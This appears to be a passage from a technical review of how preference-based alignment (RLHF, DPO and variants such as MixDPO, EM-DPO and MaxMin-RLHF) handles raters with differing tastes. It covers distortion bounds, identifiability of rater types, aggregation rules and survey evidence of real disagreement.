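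Developers often have raters compare responses sampled from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be in this case, so their exponential result may not apply to much of current practice. It is more relevant to developers who reuse someone else's preference data.

### What worst cases say about real models

A distortion of 2.53 means that some population exists for which a method delivers only about 40% of the utility it could. That population may look nothing like a chatbot's users, so the figure is not an estimate of how well chatbots serve them. If all users share the same utilities, RLHF finds the best response. The upper bounds apply to every population that fits the assumptions, but a guarantee of about 40% is not very reassuring.

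Distortion can also be low when a minority fares terribly. Rescaling the utilities in the 90/10 example to run from 0 to 1 gives response 1 an average of 0.95 and response 2 an average of 0.90. The ratio is only 1.06, even though response 2 gives a tenth of users the worst outcome on the scale. Nash learning would not help them, because response 2 wins 56% of comparisons and is therefore the Condorcet winner. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is not enough for a diverse population and leave fairness to future work.

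In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to measure how much separate groups lose. They simulated one comparison per person for training, then used held-out ratings to compare how much each group liked what it received with how much it would have liked the best single policy for that group alone. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that knew which groups each person belonged to and could serve them different coffees reduced this to 1.08.

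The ratings came from real people, so the experiment shows that ordinary differences in taste can noticeably reduce a group's utility, though the loss was much smaller than in the constructed examples. But the comparisons were simulated, and a choice of four coffees is much narrower than the range of responses a chatbot can write. People also usually have less at stake in a coffee than a student who needs to hear about a Pell Grant.

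Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test, which comes closer to language models, measured a cost of pooling helpfulness and harmlessness labels, although these reflected two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people. By contrast, the exponential distortion of RLHF and the Pareto violations of nonlinear rewards rest on proofs and constructed examples. A developer can't directly measure the loss to a minority from a single anonymous choice per person, because those choices don't show which raters belong to the minority or how strongly they feel.

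## Estimating the preferences of different kinds of rater

Suppose a developer shows raters short, medium and long answers, two at a time. In one population, half the people always prefer the shorter answer and the other half the longer one. In another, half rank medium first, short second and long last, and the other half have the reverse ranking. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but nobody in the first likes medium answers best, while half of the second does. If each person judges one pair anonymously, the developer can't tell which population the judgments came from, no matter how many are collected.

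Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that the problem remains when raters follow Bradley–Terry. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features and that the weights vary between raters. If half the raters have the opposite weights to the other half, the group as a whole chooses each response in a pair half the time, however large the weights are.

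Because $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)=1$, a rater and their exact opposite average to a win rate of 1/2 on every comparison, just like two raters with no preference. Win rates therefore show at most how far each taste outnumbers its opposite. If 60% of raters like long answers and 40% dislike them equally strongly, the win rates are the same as if 20% liked long answers and 80% didn't care about length.

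But exact opposites are a special case. Fang and colleagues distinguish strict identifiability, which must hold for every possible mixture of types, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that make up a vanishing share of possible mixtures. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that mixtures of two Bradley–Terry types are generically identifiable. Someone who knew every win rate exactly, and that there were two types, could usually work out both types. A developer doesn't know the exact win rates or the number of types, and nearly opposite types produce nearly even win rates.

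### What richer answers would add

Even on a single pair, raters can split 50–50 for several reasons. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* considers three extreme cases, which differ in what raters would do if the developer asked them twice or let them answer "equally good".

| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Rater answers "equally good" |
|---|---|---|---|
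| Everyone wavers between the two responses | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and a forced choice is a coin flip | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeated questions measure lasting disagreement. If $\tau$ is the variance between raters' average answers, counting a choice of one response as $+1$ and the other as $-1$, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that

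$$\text{disagreement between raters}-\text{disagreement within a rater}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

Asking raters the same question twice can't distinguish those who waver from those who are indifferent, but offering an "equally good" option can. The developer needs both methods to tell all three populations apart, though a small sample of each could supplement ordinary comparisons. The proof assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, given that rater's preferences, so people who remember their first answer will seem to have firmer preferences than they do. Lasting disagreement between raters may also come from reading the instructions differently rather than from having different values.

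To learn which raters have similar tastes, the developer needs each rater's answers to different pairs, not repeated answers to the same pair. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons identify one rater's weights, but this takes at least as many comparisons as there are features. With the 4,096-dimensional embeddings of Llama 3 8B as features, each rater would have to judge at least 4,096 pairs.

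A choice among three responses can reveal opposing tastes even if each rater chooses only once. Suppose half the raters give long, medium and short responses weights of 9, 3 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 3 and 9. In a comparison of any two responses, raters overall split evenly. But when offered all three, 3/13 of each group, or 23%, choose the medium one, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent. With 200 raters, that difference would be about three standard errors.

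Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics to show that such choices identify the whole distribution of weights, provided that the features vary enough and raters' tastes are independent of the responses they see. Users of a public chatbot who write their own prompts would probably violate the second condition. The theorem also requires each response's score to depend on its features. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that if every response has its own free score instead, even full rankings of three responses can't identify every mixture of two types. Finally, the theorem assumes that each rater follows Luce's formula. If raters don't, correlated noise within each person could also make medium answers unpopular, even if everyone had the same tastes.

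Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one answer per simulated user. Their method predicted the opposed personalities' choices with 52% and 55% accuracy when it learned from pairs, and 58% for both when it learned from choices among three. Models trained with the true labels reached 76% and 77%. The gain from using three options is modest, and some of it may arise because a choice among three contains more information than a choice between two.

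### Mixed logit

Economists usually represent varied tastes with the mixed logit. Each person follows McFadden's conditional logit, but the weights $\beta$ vary across the population with a distribution $f(\beta)$. The share of people who choose option $i$ from menu $S$ is the average of the logit formula over that distribution:

$$P(i\text{ from }S)=\int \frac{\exp(\beta\cdot z_i)}{\sum_{k\in S}\exp(\beta\cdot z_k)}\,f(\beta)\,d\beta$$

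Every person in this model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but the population generally doesn't. Suppose half of the commuters choosing between a car and two buses value any bus 3 units above the car, and the other half value it 3 units below. With only one bus, the car's share is 50%. Adding the second bus reduces the car's share to 2% among those who like buses and 91% among those who don't, for an average of 47%. Luce's formula with a single set of utilities would predict a share of 33% for the car.

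McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired, under mild conditions. The analyst still has to choose a family of distributions for $\beta$. The integral rarely has a simple solution, so software usually approximates it by averaging the formula over random draws of $\beta$.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring this averaging into DPO. Their random quantity is the $\beta$ in the DPO loss, which they interpret as how sharply a rater distinguishes better responses from worse ones. With $h$ for the shift in log-odds towards the winner, the loss for one comparison is

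$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

Training adjusts the distribution of $\beta$ together with the policy. One version uses a log-normal distribution and averages over 16 draws, and another uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula.

Since $\beta$ is always positive, MixDPO allows raters to differ in the strength of their preferences but not in their direction, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge. On pairwise data, it is therefore a model with one utility and a different link function. If half the raters have a $\beta$ of 0.5 and half have 1.5, a gap of 4 produces a 94% preference instead of the 98% that a common $\beta$ of 1 would give. The curve is flatter but still rises with $h$, so MixDPO can't represent people who want long answers alongside people who want short ones. It also doesn't relax IIA the way varied tastes do.

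Imai and colleagues trained two small models on three datasets. PRISM contains judgments from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Community Alignment covers several languages and cultures, but they used only the English part. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data served as a less varied comparison. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose each policy's responses over those of the model before preference training.

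| Dataset and model | DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

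The log-normal version did at least as well as DPO everywhere, but its only statistically significant gain was on PRISM with Pythia. The gamma version gained 11 points on PRISM with Pythia but lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic's data. A method that reverts to DPO when raters agree should not lose that much, so the gamma version is probably hard to optimize.

The gains are also hard to attribute to varied raters. MixDPO learns both the average and the spread of $\beta$, while the DPO baseline kept $\beta$ at 0.1. Kruzhilov's experiments showed that $\beta$ and the learning rate can change win rates by a similar amount. Imai and colleagues interpret the learned variance of $\beta$ as a measure of a dataset's heterogeneity. The variance was lower on Anthropic's data than on the other two datasets, which fits that interpretation, but careless answers could also flatten the curve.

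### Sorting raters into types

Latent-class methods allow tastes to point in different directions by assuming a small number of types, each with its own model. They need to know which answers came from the same rater, but not the rater's type. EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, alternates between guessing the types and fitting the models. (EM stands for expectation–maximization.)

Let $\eta_k$ be the current estimate of type $k$'s share of the raters, and $P_k$ the choice probabilities of its model. The probability that rater $i$ belongs to type $k$, given all of that rater's choices $c_{i1},c_{i2},\dots$, is

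$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_l \eta_l\prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}$$

Suppose two types of rater are equally common and a rater has made three choices. The model for type 1 gave those choices probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%, and the model for type 2 gave them 30%, 40% and 50%. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the probability that the rater is type 1 is 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.06), or about 85%.

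EM-DPO then trains each type's policy on everyone's comparisons, weighting each rater's comparisons by the probability that the rater belongs to that type. This rater's comparisons get a weight of 0.85 in training the policy for type 1 and 0.15 in training the other. Each type's new share is the average of its probabilities across raters. The improved policies give better estimates of each rater's type, and the cycle repeats.

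The result depends on the starting point. If both policies began with the same choice probabilities, every rater would have the same probabilities of belonging to each type, and the policies would never diverge. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore begin with a rough clustering of the raters. The developer must also choose the number of types, although real tastes probably vary continuously.

In one test, 1,500 simulated users each answered 32 survey questions according to the views of people in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. With the best-suited policy chosen for each country, EM-DPO predicted choices with an average accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO policy and 74.0% for policies trained with each user's country known. Even knowing the countries added only one percentage point, so the test is a weak measure of how well the method finds types of rater. EM-DPO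 did separate preferred answers from rejected ones by wider margins than ordinary DPO.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version that assigns each rater entirely to the best-fitting type. With 60 simulated raters from two groups, this version had sorted everyone correctly by the fourth round. But GPT-4 generated the raters' choices by following written preferences, so the groups were probably much more distinct than groups of people would be.

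### Learning the average reward

A developer who wants one policy that maximizes average reward may not need to identify every type of rater. Anonymous comparisons still aren't enough to find that policy. Procaccia and colleagues proved this, and Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to any continuous choice model, then examine what additional information about raters would make possible.

A small amount of linking allows an approximate correction. Suppose half of the raters are indifferent between two responses and the other half have a utility gap of 2, for an average of 1. Overall, 69% of choices favor the better response, which DPO interprets as a gap of 0.80. The estimate is too low because the logistic curve flattens as gaps grow. Shirali and colleagues add a term for the variance $V$ of the gap between raters, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap:

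$$P(\text{prefer the better response})\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Estimating $V$ requires data in which two judgments come from the same person. A second model estimates the probability that a random rater gives two particular verdicts. This shows how much preference probabilities vary between people. Dividing their variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an estimate of $V$. In the example, the correction raises the estimated gap from 0.80 to 1.01.

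The correction works much less well when a small group has a very strong preference. In the earlier example where 10% of users find response 2 offensive, response 2 is worse than response 1 by 0.6 on average, but the correction raises its estimated lead over response 1 from 0.24 to 0.28.

If someone from every type judges every pair, the average becomes learnable exactly. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that all $K$ types choose response 2 rather than all choosing response 1 are

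$$\prod_{u=1}^{K}e^{\Delta_u}=e^{K\bar\Delta}$$

where $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s utility gap in favor of response 2. A developer can therefore keep only the unanimous verdicts and train on them with a DPO loss in which $h$ is multiplied by $K$.

Using only unanimous verdicts wastes most of the data when types disagree. In a panel of nine people from the majority and one who finds response 2 offensive, only about one verdict in 6,400 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three types if a loss trains the policy directly and uses the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference policies. To guarantee finding the best policy, such a loss must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

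They also trained Llama 3 8B on simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Learning from unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they redrew the three verdicts on each pair until all three matched, so the experiment did not account for the data that would be lost by discarding comparisons.

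Fitting a separate reward model for each type avoids the trade-off. The developer averages the models' scores, relabels the comparisons using the average and runs ordinary DPO. This uses all the data but requires more training and storage, and it works only if the types' rewards are identifiable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* lists response times as another possible source of information about preferences, citing work from 2026.

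### What one model should do with several utilities

Even perfect estimates of each group's utilities don't determine which policy is best. Suppose response 1 is worth 0.5 to everybody. In case A, response 2 is worth 1 to 90% of users and $-10$ to the other 10%, as in the example of the offensive response. In case B, response 2 is worth 5 to the majority and 0.4 to the minority. The table shows how often each rule would produce response 2, without a KL penalty.

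| Rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize average utility | 0% | 100% |
| Maximize the worst-off group's utility | 0% | 0% |
| Minimize the largest regret | 5% | 98% |
| Match the shares of users who like each response best | 90% | 90% |
| Personalize | 100% for the majority, 0% for the minority | 100% for the majority, 0% for the minority |

At each step, MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, finds the group whose current reward is lowest and updates the policy to increase that reward. This protects the minority in case A, but in case B it gives up a large gain for the majority to avoid a loss of 0.1 for the minority. The choice of group also depends on the zero of each group's utility scale, which is arbitrary.

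A group's regret is the utility it loses compared with the best policy for that group. Chidambaram and colleagues minimize the largest regret of any group. Regret is a difference between two utilities on the same scale, so the scale's arbitrary zero cancels out, but the unit still depends on how noisy each group's choices are. On the survey data, their policy had a maximum regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. On the personality data, it had 3.44, compared with 4.14.

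Chakraborty and colleagues showed how quickly a pooled reward model can stop serving a minority. They trained the model on different mixtures of preferences from two simulated groups and measured how accurately it predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
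| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

For the same two groups, MaxMin-RLHF's responses beat the original model's 57.5% and 60.0% of the time. A policy trained on one reward pooled from the groups at a ratio of 10 to 1 won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. But MaxMin-RLHF learned from evenly balanced groups, so it is fairer to compare it with the pooled policy trained at 1 to 1, which won 56.0% and 52.0% of the time. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 was both the judge and the simulated rater. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives in this way makes training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

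Proportional representation gives each response a probability close to the share of people who like it best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, approximate this from anonymous pairs. Those pairs don't reveal the shares, but they do limit them. Anyone who likes a response best will choose it in every comparison, so its share of favorites can't exceed its lowest win rate, $u_i$. Their policy generates each response with probability

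$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Among the five people who ranked three colors, the lowest win rate $u_i$ is 40% for red, 60% for blue and 0% for green. The policy therefore names red 40% of the time and blue 60%, matching the share of people who like each color best. If raters split evenly on every pair of short, medium and long answers, each answer has a $u_i$ of 50% and a probability of one third, even if nobody likes medium answers best.

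Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always represent people proportionally and choose the Condorcet winner, so they add a setting that shifts their method between the two goals. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy beat a random choice of film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. The proportional policy gave every film a probability of at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, whereas RLHF gave some people's favorites zero probability.

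The win rate fell less when they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated preferences about style. It was 84.0%, against 84.8% for DPO, while the guaranteed fraction of each group's share rose from 38% to 50%. On preferences about the level of expertise, proportionality barely improved, from 13% to 14%.

Proportionality makes the most sense when one user sees many responses, or when the range of views matters in itself. In case A, people offended by the response would still see it 90% of the time under proportionality.

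Personalization avoids this compromise if the developer can tell a user's type. EM-DPO already has a policy for each type, and the formula for $\gamma_{ik}$ could estimate a new user's type from a few choices. A user with no history would still need a default policy. Shirali and colleagues note that a shared standard of truth or safety may sometimes matter more than individual preferences.

### How much do real raters disagree?

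Most of these tests used simulated raters, so their results depend on how different the researchers made the groups. Surveys show large differences between real groups. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 poll of young Malaysians about privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups. Overall, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. The overall split was nearly even at least partly because groups leaned in opposite directions.

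Differences of this kind don't always affect which answer ranks first. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of political groups for 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, then varied how often each answer appeared in simulated comparisons. The Borda ranking depends on these frequencies only when groups differ. It could change on 306 questions (20%), and the top answer changed on 136.

There is less evidence about chatbot responses. PRISM records rater characteristics such as age, education and employment, so researchers can check which groups a policy serves. Imai and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on PRISM with DPO and found that the margin by which the policy favored the chosen response differed clearly across education groups. Groups with fewer raters tended to have smaller margins. The smaller margins could reflect different tastes, but noisier judgments in those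 groups would also produce them.

Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards answers that are valid from different cultural perspectives, and some participants' written reasons support this.

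The 79% figure on its own is weaker evidence. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted them independently at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The high acceptance rate may mean only that people often find several answers good enough. A forced choice between two such answers would still record a preference.
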